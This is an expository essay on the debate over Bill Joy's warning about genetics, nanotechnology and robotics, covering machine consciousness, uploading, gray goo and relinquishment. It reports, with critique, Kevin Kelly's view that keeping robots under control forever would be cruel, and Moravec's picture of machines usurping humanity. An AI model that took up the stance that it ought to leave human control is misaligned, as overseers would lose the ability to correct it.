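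### Other reviewers

Colin McGinn, a philosopher at Rutgers University, had reviewed both books in *The New York Times* on January 3, 1999, along with Neil Gershenfeld's *When Things Start to Think*. According to Tech Monitor, he faulted all three for relying too much on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. McGinn regarded the test as an application of behaviorism, the doctrine that psychology should deal only with outward behavior. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, quoted him as calling the Chinese Room argument "devastating" and the last chapter of *Robot* "bizarre and incomprehensible". Moravec replied that McGinn, having rejected the first step of his argument, unsurprisingly had trouble with the next three.

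Lanier distrusted the Turing test for a different reason. A judge might fail to tell the machine from the person because the machine had become more intelligent or because the person had become less so. He thought people were already becoming less intelligent in this way, as when Americans borrowed money they did not need just to raise the credit ratings that simple programs calculated for them.

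Other reviewers distrusted the forecasts themselves. Talbott (1999), in *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, objected that Kurzweil presented computers that claim to be conscious, and virtual sex with software, as sober extrapolation. Ian Hutchinson, a plasma physicist at MIT, pointed out that futurologists had often published such ideas as science fiction, which protected the ideas from factual criticism because readers of fiction suspend disbelief (Hutchinson (2000), *Essay Review*).

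### Displacement by unconscious machines

Searle wrote that Deep Blue mattered no more to human chess than a steel robot that nobody could tackle would matter to human football. That is true as long as people want to watch human players, but a team owner who only wanted touchdowns would use the robot.

Neither Moravec's argument about competition nor Kaczynski's about dependence relies on machines being conscious, because both concern only what machines can do. A robot company could outbid people for farmland even if its robots were not conscious. Searle's point in the hotel bar is a serious objection to merger, however, since a person who exchanged a living brain for an unconscious machine would be dead.

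If Searle was right, replacement would therefore be just as possible but much worse, because a world run by machines that experience nothing might be full of inventions but would have no one to benefit from them. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, later moderated a debate between Kurzweil and David Gelernter on whether people could build only superintelligent "zombies" of this kind (*Kurzweil debate on consciousness*, 2017).

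### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Gradual replacement of a living brain is a useful test of these views, because it starts with someone who is certainly conscious and ends with a machine. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, described how a robot surgeon might do it:

1. The surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake and scans a clump of about 100 neurons.
2. It writes a program that behaves as the clump does and runs it on a computer beside the operating table.
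3. The patient presses a button that switches between the neurons and the program, and checks that there is no difference.
4. The surgeon makes the connection to the program permanent, removes the neurons, and moves on to the next clump.

According to Moravec, the patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought, but by the end the mind is running on the computer. A brain of 100 billion neurons contains a billion such clumps, so replacing one clump per second would take about 32 years. Replacing single neurons would take a hundred times as long, but the argument would be the same.

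Kurzweil used a similar argument in his book. Cochlear implants and implants for Parkinson's disease already do the work of damaged nerve tissue, so he asked what would stop engineers from gradually replacing the rest while preserving the person's mental life. Searle replied that Kurzweil was abandoning the book's main thesis with this argument. Kurzweil had written that "we will be software, not hardware", but an implant works because of what it physically does to the nerves around it.

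Searle's reply exposes a real inconsistency, but he does not say in it what would happen to the patient. He had described one possibility in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in which the patient's experience slowly shrinks while their behavior stays the same. The patient goes blind and tries to say so, but hears their own voice calmly describing what is in front of them.

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argued in 1995 that consciousness was unlikely to fade as a patient's neurons were replaced with artificial parts. If it did, the patient would have only faint experiences halfway through but would sincerely insist that they were vivid, despite reasoning perfectly well about everything else. Chalmers found it no more plausible that consciousness would vanish suddenly when one particular neuron was replaced, and he concluded that experience would most likely survive the whole operation.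 This is probably the best argument that a computer could be conscious, though it depends on the replacement parts copying everything that matters about what neurons do. The patient's report cannot confirm that experience survived, because a program that reproduces the brain's behavior will make the patient say that nothing has changed whether or not it did.

### A copy made while the original lives

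Kurzweil was much less sure than his reputation suggests that a copy of him would be him. In Kurzweil (2000), *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, he imagined researchers scanning his brain and starting a "New Ray" on a computer. New Ray would remember growing up in Queens and walking into the scanner, and would be delighted that the technology worked. New Ray could argue that he was the real Ray, since a person resembles the pattern water makes as it flows around a rock, which stays the same while the water changes. But if someone told the original Ray that his old body was no longer needed, he would object. "He is not me, because I'm still here," Kurzweil wrote. On a *Partisan Review* panel, Kurzweil (2000) added that he would probably be jealous of the copy, which would be better placed to fulfill his dreams.

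Two years later he saw that this answer caused trouble for gradual replacement as well. His reasoning in Kurzweil (2002), *2002 : What Is Your Question?* goes as follows:

1. A copy made while I am alive is not me.
2. If someone makes the copy and then destroys me, that is the end of me.
3. Gradual replacement has the same result, a new version and no old one, so it is also the end of me.
4. My body constantly replaces its own material, so I should be coming to an end all the time.

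Kurzweil found the last step hard to accept and left the question open. He exaggerated how fast the body changes, since most neurons last a lifetime and keep the same atoms in their DNA, but the puzzle does not depend on the speed. The third step is the doubtful one, because two processes can have the same result and still differ in whether someone survives them. For example, a club that replaces its members one by one over fifty years is still the same club, but a new club that opens across the street with identical rules is a different one.

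Moravec rejected the first step. His view, which he called "pattern identity", was that a person is the process going on in the head and body, and the material that supports it is "mere jelly". He compared a person to a sentence, which remains one message however many books contain it. He held that if a machine makes two copies of someone and immediately destroys one, nobody has died, but if both live separately for a year, they become different people and destroying either is murder. He thought that for anyone with a recent backup, fear of death would be an instinct left over from when each person had only one copy.

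This is consistent, but it is hard to accept from the point of view of the copy that is about to die, because a person, unlike a sentence in a book, cares which copy survives. In his review, Searle raised the practical problem of who would vote, own the house and be married to the spouse if someone made a million copies.

Moravec's view also implies less immortality than it appears to. He expected uploaded people to exchange memories and skills until they remembered mostly other people's experiences and the "very concept of you" became fuzzy. If a person is a pattern, a change that large would end the person, even if no copy was ever destroyed.

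### Mind children

Moravec called the machines descendants because they would inherit human culture. Besides inheriting their bodies through genes, people inherit language, science and customs from what others say, write and build. In passages of *Mind Children* collected by organism.earth, Moravec argued that this cultural inheritance already matters enormously and that machines would eventually carry it on without human biology. He wrote, without meaning it as a warning, that humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The poet Brad Leithauser, who reviewed the book for *The New Yorker*, thought Moravec was asking readers to redraw the tree of life at its roots, where the main division had been between plants and animals (Leithauser (1989), *No Loyalty to DNA*). A review of *Robot* in New York Press (1999) reported that humans were now advised to "gracefully retire".

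Moravec himself did not want to retire, and having mind children was evidently not enough for him. In Moravec (1989), *After Life*, he called it disappointing to live a long time only to have intelligent machines explain their discoveries in "baby-talk". He wanted to upload himself and join them.

Inheriting a people's culture does not make someone their descendant. An invading army can take over a city's libraries and learn its language without becoming the inhabitants' descendants. People usually feel related to their children partly because they raised them and partly because children have the same kinds of feelings. Moravec expected robots to learn from people, so they might meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second depends on whether they feel anything, which is the question at issue in the argument with Searle.

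Joy thought it far more likely that the robots "would in no sense be our children" and that humanity would be lost along the way. He had the same doubt about people who uploaded themselves, and Moravec's picture of minds dissolving into shared memories gives that doubt some support. According to the attendee's report published by the Ceptual Institute, Joy's greatest worry at Stanford was the "mindlessness" of computers, which could process vast amounts of information but had no values to guide them.

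Danny Hillis was probably right that people would get used to gradual change, but they could get used to it even if they had lost something. In the case of the replaced brain, the patient would keep saying that everything was fine even if Searle was right and the patient's experience had faded, so Hillis's prediction would still come true.

### Kelly's answer to the question

Kevin Kelly discussed the symposium's title one word at a time, beginning with "2100". At 25 years per generation, he calculated, civilization was 400 generations old and 2100 was only four generations away. He said that if people turned into robots by then, they would have had the shortest lifespan of any species in history. Kelly confused the age of civilization with the age of the species, since *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, or some 12,000 generations.

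He predicted a hundred-year identity crisis for humanity, after which people would be amazed that anyone in 2000 had thought they knew what a human was. He expected humans to redefine themselves rather than disappear. He adopted Moravec's idea that robots would be our mind children and added that it would be cruel to keep them under control forever. To him, training them as good citizens meant giving them values that would let them make responsible decisions on their own.

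Kelly, however, described the same machines as "artificial aliens" when he discussed the word "spiritual". He expected people to build millions of kinds of minds, most of them as unlike a human mind as a calculator's or a dolphin's. He thought meeting them would be the most spiritual event anyone could imagine.

These two descriptions do not fit together well. Parents can teach a child fairness because the child already wants affection, feels shame and notices when others are hurt. A calculator has none of these traits, and an alien mind might not either, so raising one to be a good citizen would be much harder than raising a teenager. Kelly also hoped that robots would value humans as humans value other creatures, which is not very reassuring because people have driven many creatures they value to extinction.

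### Who "we" would be

Lanier proposed that everyone draws a "circle of empathy" around the beings they treat as approximate equals, with respect and rights, while everything outside it matters less to them. He left computers outside. Some of his reasons were practical, such as his belief that people who expect intelligent computers put up with bad software. But he also thought that experience was the one thing nobody could dismiss as an illusion, since an illusion is itself an experience. He said that his choice, like everyone else's, was ultimately a matter of faith.

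The patient with the gradually replaced brain makes it hard for Lanier to draw his circle of empathy. The patient starts inside the circle and ends as a computer. No single neuron seems important enough to put someone outside it, and friends would notice no change. If they keep the patient inside, as most probably would, they have admitted a computer. Lanier could still exclude machines that had never been human, but he would then be judging minds by their origin instead of their material.

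Hofstadter asked the Stanford audience in rhyme, "Who will be 'we' in '93?", meaning 2093 or any later century. If "we" comes to include machines, humanity will have changed rather than been replaced. But whoever is alive in 2093 will use "we" to mean themselves, just as the descendants of conquerors call a country theirs. The patient with the replaced brain would use "we" to mean humanity. A robot built from identical circuits and educated with the same books might too, and examining their hardware would not show which of them had once been human.

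## Joy's argument that self-copying technologies are a new kind of danger

Kurzweil and Moravec expected humanity to leave heirs of some kind. Two of the three technologies in Joy's Wired essay, genetics and nanotechnology, could kill everyone without leaving any. Joy grouped them with robotics because he thought all three had a property that bombs lack. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

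1. The products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) can copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a large one.
2. Making them takes knowledge, but no rare materials or large facilities.
3. They have valuable commercial uses, so many companies will develop them.
4. A small group or a careless laboratory could therefore cause destruction that once took a state.

Joy contrasted this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear bomb required closely guarded information and uranium or plutonium that almost nobody could get. Biological and chemical weapons usually required large programs. Governments did most of this work in military laboratories, whereas companies were doing almost all of the research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

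Joy feared deliberate attacks as well as accidents. He remembered Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a disease that kills selectively. Joy wrote that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. He also expected nanotechnological weapons that would attack only one region, or only people with certain genes, so an attacker would not have to be suicidal to use them.

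### Copying, knowledge and commerce

"A bomb is blown up only once," Joy wrote, but one robot can become many. He knew about runaway copying from his work on computer networks, where he considered it a nuisance that could at worst take down a network. Even self-copying software can do more harm than that. In 2017 NotPetya, a self-spreading program released by Russian military intelligence, halted port terminals in several countries and caused about $10 billion in damage.

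Joy's contrast between old weapons and new, self-copying ones is least clear in biology, because smallpox and plague spread from person to person long before anyone could edit a gene. The new danger there was that more people might be able to make such a disease or design a worse one.

That depends on the second premise. George Dyson, the historian who had criticized the title of Joy's essay, agreed with Joy on this premise. In his letter to Wired, he wrote that anyone could already order DNA over the phone for a dollar a base, the unit of DNA length. He thought that a few credit cards and supplier accounts might soon be enough to create a designer organism. Two years later, researchers in New York announced that they had built a working poliovirus from mail-order DNA. Its genome is about 7,500 bases long and would have cost about $7,500 at the price Dyson gave.

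But those researchers were experienced virologists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, its own laboratories and ample money, and it tried for years to make biological weapons. When it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighborhood in 1993, nobody fell ill, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Two years later, the cult killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon, the nerve gas sarin. Laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by practice and that published papers leave out, so the knowledge Joy had in mind was much harder to acquire than a recipe.

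The third premise amused some people who had tried to sell new technology. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, wrote that he wondered more often where the gas pedals were than where the brakes were. Richard Wallace, who had built a chat program called Alice, pointed out that most people in robotics and AI were barely making a living.

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, made a more general case using the examples of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but that protests, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had nearly halted nuclear power's growth. Genetically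 modified crops had seemed unstoppable in early 1999, but a year later their makers were struggling with consumer boycotts, and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

This is a good answer to the idea that whatever is profitable will go ahead. It is less reassuring about attacks, because a group that wants to kill people doesn't depend on customers. A boycott also leaves everything a company has already published in circulation.

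### Gray goo

Joy took his worst case from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularized nanotechnology. Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. In his example, one assembler floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, their number has doubled 36 times, to more than 68 billion. In less than two days, the copies would outweigh the earth if the chemicals did not run out.

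The bottle would run dry long before then. The descendants of a gut bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would likewise outweigh the earth within two days if they didn't run out of food. To create gray goo, somebody would have to build a replicator that can live on whatever it finds outdoors. Drexler wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real ones and cover the land with inedible foliage, and that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust in days. He added that such replicators need not be gray or gooey, and that the name was a reminder that something able to wipe out life might still be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass.

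Joy thought the breakthrough needed to make assemblers would quite likely come by 2020. His main evidence was molecular electronics, whose profits he expected to draw investment into the rest of nanotechnology. But a molecule that works as a switch in a circuit cannot build anything, so success in molecular electronics would have left most of the work on assemblers undone. Brown and Duguid had worked at Xerox with Drexler and with Merkle, who spoke at Stanford. They accepted that computer simulations had shown such devices to be possible in theory, but said that nobody had worked out how to get from the simulations to a practical machine.

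Robert Freitas, who studied medical uses of nanotechnology, tried to calculate how fast gray goo could spread. In a paper archived by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, he called the scenario "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment. Replicators would give off heat as they took apart living matter and rebuilt it. Freitas estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the world by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume everything, far longer than Drexler's "days". Faster ones would run hotter and so be easier to detect, but people would still need a way to destroy any replicators they found.

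In June 2004 Drexler himself argued that nobody needed to build a free-living replicator. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced the paper, which he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They proposed desktop-sized factories in which conveyor belts carry parts between specialized machines fixed in place. These machines could not feed on natural materials or mutate. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), talk of gray goo had long hampered rational debate about the field, and Drexler told the journal *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term.

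The factories would make an accident of the kind Joy feared very unlikely. They would not prevent someone from building gray goo on purpose, but Drexler and Phoenix thought this would be very difficult. They considered ordinary weapons made in such factories the more serious problem. Joy's date of 2020 has passed, and no one has yet built an assembler of the kind Drexler described.

### From an intelligent robot to a robot species

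Joy thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that from there it was "only a small step to a robot species", meaning robots that make improved copies of themselves. He gave little argument for this step, but he mentioned a sign that copying might be easier than people assumed. The biologist Stuart Kauffman had written in *Nature* about a peptide, a short chain of 32 amino acids, that helps to make more of itself.

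Brown and Duguid called the leap from the peptide to a robot species "extremely large". They wrote that futurologists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all the others easy. The peptide copies itself only in a limited sense, by joining two halves that chemists have already made.

A robot's body is harder to copy than its program, which any suitable computer can duplicate in minutes. An intelligent robot might know as much as a good engineer, but no engineer can make a computer chip alone. A machine that prints the most advanced chips has more than 100,000 parts, and the companies that supply those parts depend on mines, refineries and power stations. In 1980, a NASA study group designed a self-copying factory for the moon. The factory would start with about 100 tons of equipment, and the group still expected to ship some parts, such as electronics, from Earth.

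The step is therefore large for a single robot. It is smaller if robots are numerous and can do every job in the mines and factories, because the robot economy can then grow without people even though no individual robot can reproduce. Moravec had such an economy in mind when he wrote about competition for land and energy. Robots in Japan already help assemble other robots, but people still do much of the work that supplies them.

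Brown and Duguid also thought computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language and common sense. Advances in AI have since made that part of their objection outdated. Those advances have also made robotics the worst fit for Joy's second premise. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of scarce chips in enormous buildings, which is closer to a nuclear program than to a mail-order laboratory. But once a company publishes a trained model, anyone with far cheaper equipment can run a copy.

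### What the extinction estimates rest on

Joy cited two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more in *The End of the World* (1996), while Kurzweil gave humanity a "better than even chance" of survival. Joy observed that neither estimate included terrible outcomes short of extinction.

Joy did not mention that Leslie's 30 percent figure covers the next five centuries. If the danger stayed constant, that would be about 7 percent per century. Leslie reached the 30 percent figure by judgment, after reviewing hazards such as nuclear war, disease and runaway technology, and another careful reader of the same list might have said 3 percent or 60 percent.

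In a note, Joy added that Leslie considered the risk substantially higher for anyone who accepts the "doomsday argument" of the physicist Brandon Carter. The argument assumes that each person is a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A person is 1,000 times as likely to be about the hundred-billionth born if the total is 200 billion as if it is 200 trillion. Someone in that position who had given the smaller total a 1 percent chance should now give it about 91 percent.

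Philosophers still dispute whether people should reason about themselves as if they were randomly drawn. Joy also acknowledges in a note that the argument can only revise an estimate a person already has, not produce one by itself.

Kurzweil gave no calculation to support his phrase, which is consistent with any chance of disaster below one half. It is useful mainly because he was an optimist and had no wish to exaggerate the danger.

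George Gilder, at whose conference Joy had met Kurzweil, was more skeptical. In a 2001 article in *The American Spectator*, he and Richard Vigilante doubted that the dangers were real. Kurzweil shared their dislike of relinquishment but agreed with Joy that the dangers were real and that self-copying machines were feasible. He was committed to this view because his own forecasts included swarms of tiny robots working inside the brain.

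### Attackers and defenders

Moravec replied to Joy at Stanford with the example of dynamite. He said that dynamite in effect reproduces itself too, because the knowledge of how to make it passes from person to person through books. People such as Kaczynski do misuse explosives, but societies have developed ways to contain the harm, much as living things evolved immune systems after the first pathogens appeared. If someone engineered a disease, Moravec expected considerable damage at first, but he thought the world would then mobilize a thousand times as many people against it as had worked to create it.

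The comparison with dynamite leaves out the self-copying that worried Joy. People can spread the recipe for dynamite, but an explosion doesn't copy itself as a contagious disease does. If cases of a disease double every three days, waiting thirty days to contain it multiplies them by about 1,000.

The Covid-19 pandemic gave some support to both men. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators had authorized vaccines by December, much sooner than for any earlier new disease. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Defenders had far greater resources, as Moravec predicted, but they needed time to use them.

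Moravec also expected people to learn, partly by trial and error, which uses of technology to accept. But according to Craig Kaplan's notes, published by the Ceptual Institute, Holland told the audience that avoiding big mistakes from which nobody can recover mattered most.

The journalist Gregg Easterbrook, whom Joy had cited in his essay, argued in his letter to Wired that a new species may beat its rivals, but competition from something else always brings it back into balance. This can happen too late to save the rivals. A fungus that reached the United States around 1900 killed about four billion American chestnut trees, and it slowed down mainly because it ran out of large trees. Easterbrook also allowed one possible exception, human intellect, which is important in a debate about machines more intelligent than people.

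Merkle made two distinctions that help sort out these replies. He first separated accidents from deliberate misuse. Engineers can prevent many accidents by building machines that cannot survive outside a factory, as Drexler later proposed, but an attacker will leave out such safeguards. Merkle also separated technologies that favor attack, such as nuclear weapons, from those that favor defense, such as castles. He said nobody yet knew which kind nanotechnology was, and that more research was the way to find out.

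Joy asked Merkle whether biological weapons favored offense or defense. "I'm not sure," Merkle answered, according to the contributor who summarized the day for Slashdot and found the reply embarrassing. The attendee who reported for the Ceptual Institute remembered the question as about nanotechnology and thought Merkle had fudged his answer. The attendee may have confused two exchanges, because a Slashdot reader who was there recalled that Joy also asked the audience the same question about nanotechnology. About half raised their hands for offense and a third for defense. Merkle then asked who thought the matter needed more study, and more than two thirds did.

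Joy's question exposed a weakness in the plan to study first and decide later. Scientists had studied biological weapons for most of a century, yet Merkle, a well-informed speaker, still could not say which side they favored. His uncertainty was reasonable, because the answer depends on the disease and on how well prepared the victims are.

### Joy's objection to shields

Drexler had proposed an active shield of nanomachines against gray goo, which would destroy dangerous replicators as an immune system for the living world. Joy thought the shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect and nothing could guarantee that the shield would not attack the living world.

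Joy also cited the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had called a complete national shield nonsense, because even a good defense would let a few percent of the missiles through. He thought a total defense might be possible in a century or so, but that the technology would also produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles. Joy concluded that no one could build shields against GNR technologies in time, and that developing the shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

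This argument is convincing for a shield that copies itself and selects its own targets. Joy extended it to robotics and genetic engineering, where it is much less convincing. Vaccines, air filters and laboratories that monitor for new diseases all protect people, and none could consume the biosphere if it failed.

Joy seems to have come to see some value in such defenses. In 2006 the venture capital firm where he was a partner set up a $200 million fund for companies working against pandemics and biological attacks. But Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* quotes a later talk in which he said that more technology could not solve the problem of managing technology.

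### Which of the three dangers came first

Several of Wired's readers thought Joy had given too much attention to nanotechnology. The physicist Freeman Dyson, George's father, wrote that the real dangers to human existence came from biotechnology. If anyone ever built a self-reproducing robot, he expected it to use the more powerful and flexible designs that biologists were discovering. Rich Gold, a research manager at Xerox, thought nanotechnology was 30 to 50 years away and found robots less worrying. He wanted people to treat genetic engineering like plutonium, as a danger of about the same size. But plutonium is much easier to guard because it is rare and radioactive, while a DNA sequence can be stored in a computer file.

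Dyson and Gold were right about the order. Lucas Graves revisited the essay for Wired's fifteenth anniversary in 2008 and reported that none of the three technologies had advanced far enough to make Joy's scenario come true. But a small biological version of it had already happened. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory. The attack fitted Joy's warning about individuals and Moravec's guess that an engineered disease would most likely come from a military laboratory, except that the anthrax was not engineered and does not normally spread from person to person.

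No one is known to have killed large numbers of people with an engineered organism in the quarter century since Joy's essay. This suggests that the need for practical skill protected the world better than Joy had expected. It does not prove that the danger was imaginary, since, as Brown and Duguid pointed out, some warnings prevent what they predict because people act on them.

AI may be weakening that protection. In 2025 AI models outscored most expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problem-solving, and leading companies added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Such tests measure advice, and a person would still have to get the materials and do the work. But the models can give advice on what has gone wrong in an experiment, which published papers tend to leave out and Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

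The evidence from computer security is more direct, because attackers are already using AI. During 2025 and 2026, AI agents did a growing share of the work of breaking into computer systems, which made attacks faster and cheaper even when the methods were old. Defenders have used the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within a day, although many owners are slow to install it. Vaccines take months to develop and give to people, so equally good advice to attackers would probably do more harm in biology than in computing.

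## Whether dangerous research could be given up

Joy wanted scientists to leave some research undone because he did not trust defenses to keep up with self-copying weapons, and he thought that knowledge alone would soon be enough to build them. In his *Wired* essay, he defined this relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". It goes further than a weapons ban, which can still let a country study the science behind the weapon.

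Joy proposed giving up dangerous research after ruling out two alternatives. One was a system of shields, which he thought too dangerous to build. The other was to settle the galaxy before disaster struck, using probes that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. He asked who would take responsibility for the majority of people, who would be left behind. He also thought the colonists might well take their problems with them.

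Joy did not list the research he wanted scientists to stop, and critics such as Kurzweil took him to mean whole fields, including nanotechnology. When Reiss (2003) asked about solutions in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Joy answered that including a set of them would have made his essay less striking.

### Lessons from the atomic bomb

Joy took his main warning from the example of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. The United States had started the project because it feared Germany would build a bomb first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some physicists thought the work should stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing, so that the United Nations would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy suspected the real reason was the project's momentum, because the first test was only about two months away.

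The physicists also went ahead with the test despite a calculation that it had a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world by setting fire to the atmosphere. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that risk amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. Edward Teller, whose earlier calculation had raised the worry, said he later ruled out the possibility entirely.

In 1946 Oppenheimer helped write a plan for an international agency that would take over dangerous nuclear work, which Joy called a form of relinquishment. The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, added penalties for countries that broke the rules. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. Joy cited the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that the penalties had doomed the plan but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it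 anyway.

Joy concluded that people have to act before an arms race begins. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, started only in 1957, which he thought was about 15 years too late. But the failure of the Baruch Plan also gives reason to doubt that relinquishment could work. The plan failed even though the United States and the Soviet Union had been allies a year earlier, everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and inspectors could have concentrated on a small number of mines and factories. Joy himself thought the situation in 1945 was simpler than the one in 2000, except that in 2000 no war was forcing governments to hurry.

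### The biological weapons precedent

Joy took hope from the American decision to give up biological weapons, which he called "a shining example of relinquishment". President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would do this whatever other countries did. As Joy explained it, such weapons took an enormous effort to create, but rogue states or terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country was safer without them. Treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed.

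The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then enlarged its own biological weapons program. The program employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992.

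Joy left all of this out of his essay. *Guiding Science* (Scheinin, 2001) describes a February 2001 talk in which he even cited a vaccine-resistant anthrax strain as a reason for alarm. Russian scientists had made the strain in 1990, eighteen years after the treaty that Joy had offered as a model.

The American decision is also a weaker precedent than Joy hoped. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, so it lost little by giving up biological ones. It gave up only the weapons, and its scientists kept studying anthrax and other diseases to prepare defenses. Joy's definition requires limiting the pursuit of knowledge, which the government never did. According to the FBI, the anthrax in the letters of 2001 came from that defensive research.

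Still, the treaty probably helped. Investigators have found only a few secret programs since, and no government openly claims a right to have biological weapons.

### Inspections and an oath

Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult, especially where forbidden work was hard to tell from legitimate work. Since most of the research was commercial, inspectors would have to examine companies' computer networks as well as their laboratories. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He suggested new protections for intellectual property so that companies could accept inspections without losing trade secrets.

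Bill Joy had in mind a much larger version of the verification system for biological weapons, but the 1972 treaty banning those weapons has no inspectors. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have created inspectors, partly because American officials feared that inspections would expose companies' secrets.

The chemical weapons treaty is a better model. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, its inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites a year. A company may cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go if it can show in another way that it is not making weapons. But a chemical plant is large and stays in one place, while anyone can send a gene sequence or a computer program abroad in seconds.

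Inspectors would also need help from people inside the laboratories. Joy therefore wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like doctors' Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so harmed them personally. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, had already called on all scientists to stop developing weapons of mass destruction. In a letter to Wired, the mathematician David Isles gave the example of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who publicly refused in 1947 to help Boeing develop missiles. Boeing built missiles without him, so an oath would work only if nearly everyone with the necessary skills kept it.

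In his February 2001 talk, Joy also proposed that companies put a price on the risk of disaster and include it in their accounts, and that governments limit free speech to keep dangerous technical knowledge from spreading. The pricing proposal is hard to reconcile with a note in his own essay, which cites David Forrest's argument that if developers had to pay for any damage they caused, then in theory nobody should develop nanotechnology, because no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere. Pricing could still discourage smaller accidents, because insurers can estimate and cover their cost.

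By late 2003 Joy had written two book manuscripts, one to raise the alarm and one about what to do. He told Reiss that people no longer needed the first, and that he was holding back the second because he was still unhappy with its solutions.

### Secret laboratories and rival countries

In his letter to Wired, Kurzweil objected that giving up broad areas of technology would drive them underground, where nobody would regulate the work and terrorists and other irresponsible people would have all the expertise. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he added that nanotechnology was not a single project that anyone could cancel, because it resulted from a general trend toward making things smaller and many groups were working on it for different reasons. He later told Congress, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, that a broad ban would interfere with the benefits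 and make the dangers worse.

John Gilmore, a cofounder of the online civil liberties group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, did not believe everyone on earth would ever agree to a ban. He wrote that enforcing one would take a worldwide police state and would work about as well as the war on drugs.

But secret research is harder than the drug trade. Drug makers follow old recipes and have millions of paying customers, while researchers need trained colleagues, special equipment and results from other laboratories. Terrorists have trouble getting all of these, as Aum Shinrikyo's failure with anthrax suggests. A government can supply them in secret, as the Soviet Union did. The objection is therefore more convincing about states than about the terrorists Kurzweil had in mind.

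Merkle gave three reasons against relinquishment at Stanford, according to Craig Kaplan's notes, published by the Ceptual Institute:

- Without research, people do not understand what they are talking about.
- "Bad guys" will get the technology anyway.
- Technology can save lives.

An accident that Joy cited in 2001 supports Merkle's point about ignorance. Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice created a disease that killed the mice. Few people would have thought to ban research on mouse contraceptives, and other scientists learned from the accident what to watch for. But the researchers published their results, so anyone who wanted to make a deadlier virus could learn from them too. Joy wanted to limit research because it informs attackers as well as defenders.

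In *Valley to Bill Joy* (Chaudhry 2000), Merkle called relinquishment "not possible and foolish" because other countries might develop the technology. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that this can happen. But people also overestimate their rivals. American scientists raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, whose scientists never came close, and Soviet spies then copied the American design. Some Soviet officials reportedly justified the biological weapons program by assuming that the Americans had secretly kept theirs.

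### Lives lost by waiting

Merkle's last reason, that technology saves lives, is also a moral objection, which the philosopher Max More stated more strongly. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He thought it indefensible to give up technologies that might cure diseases while people were still dying of them. Kurzweil similarly asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments had to stop because someone might misuse the same methods.

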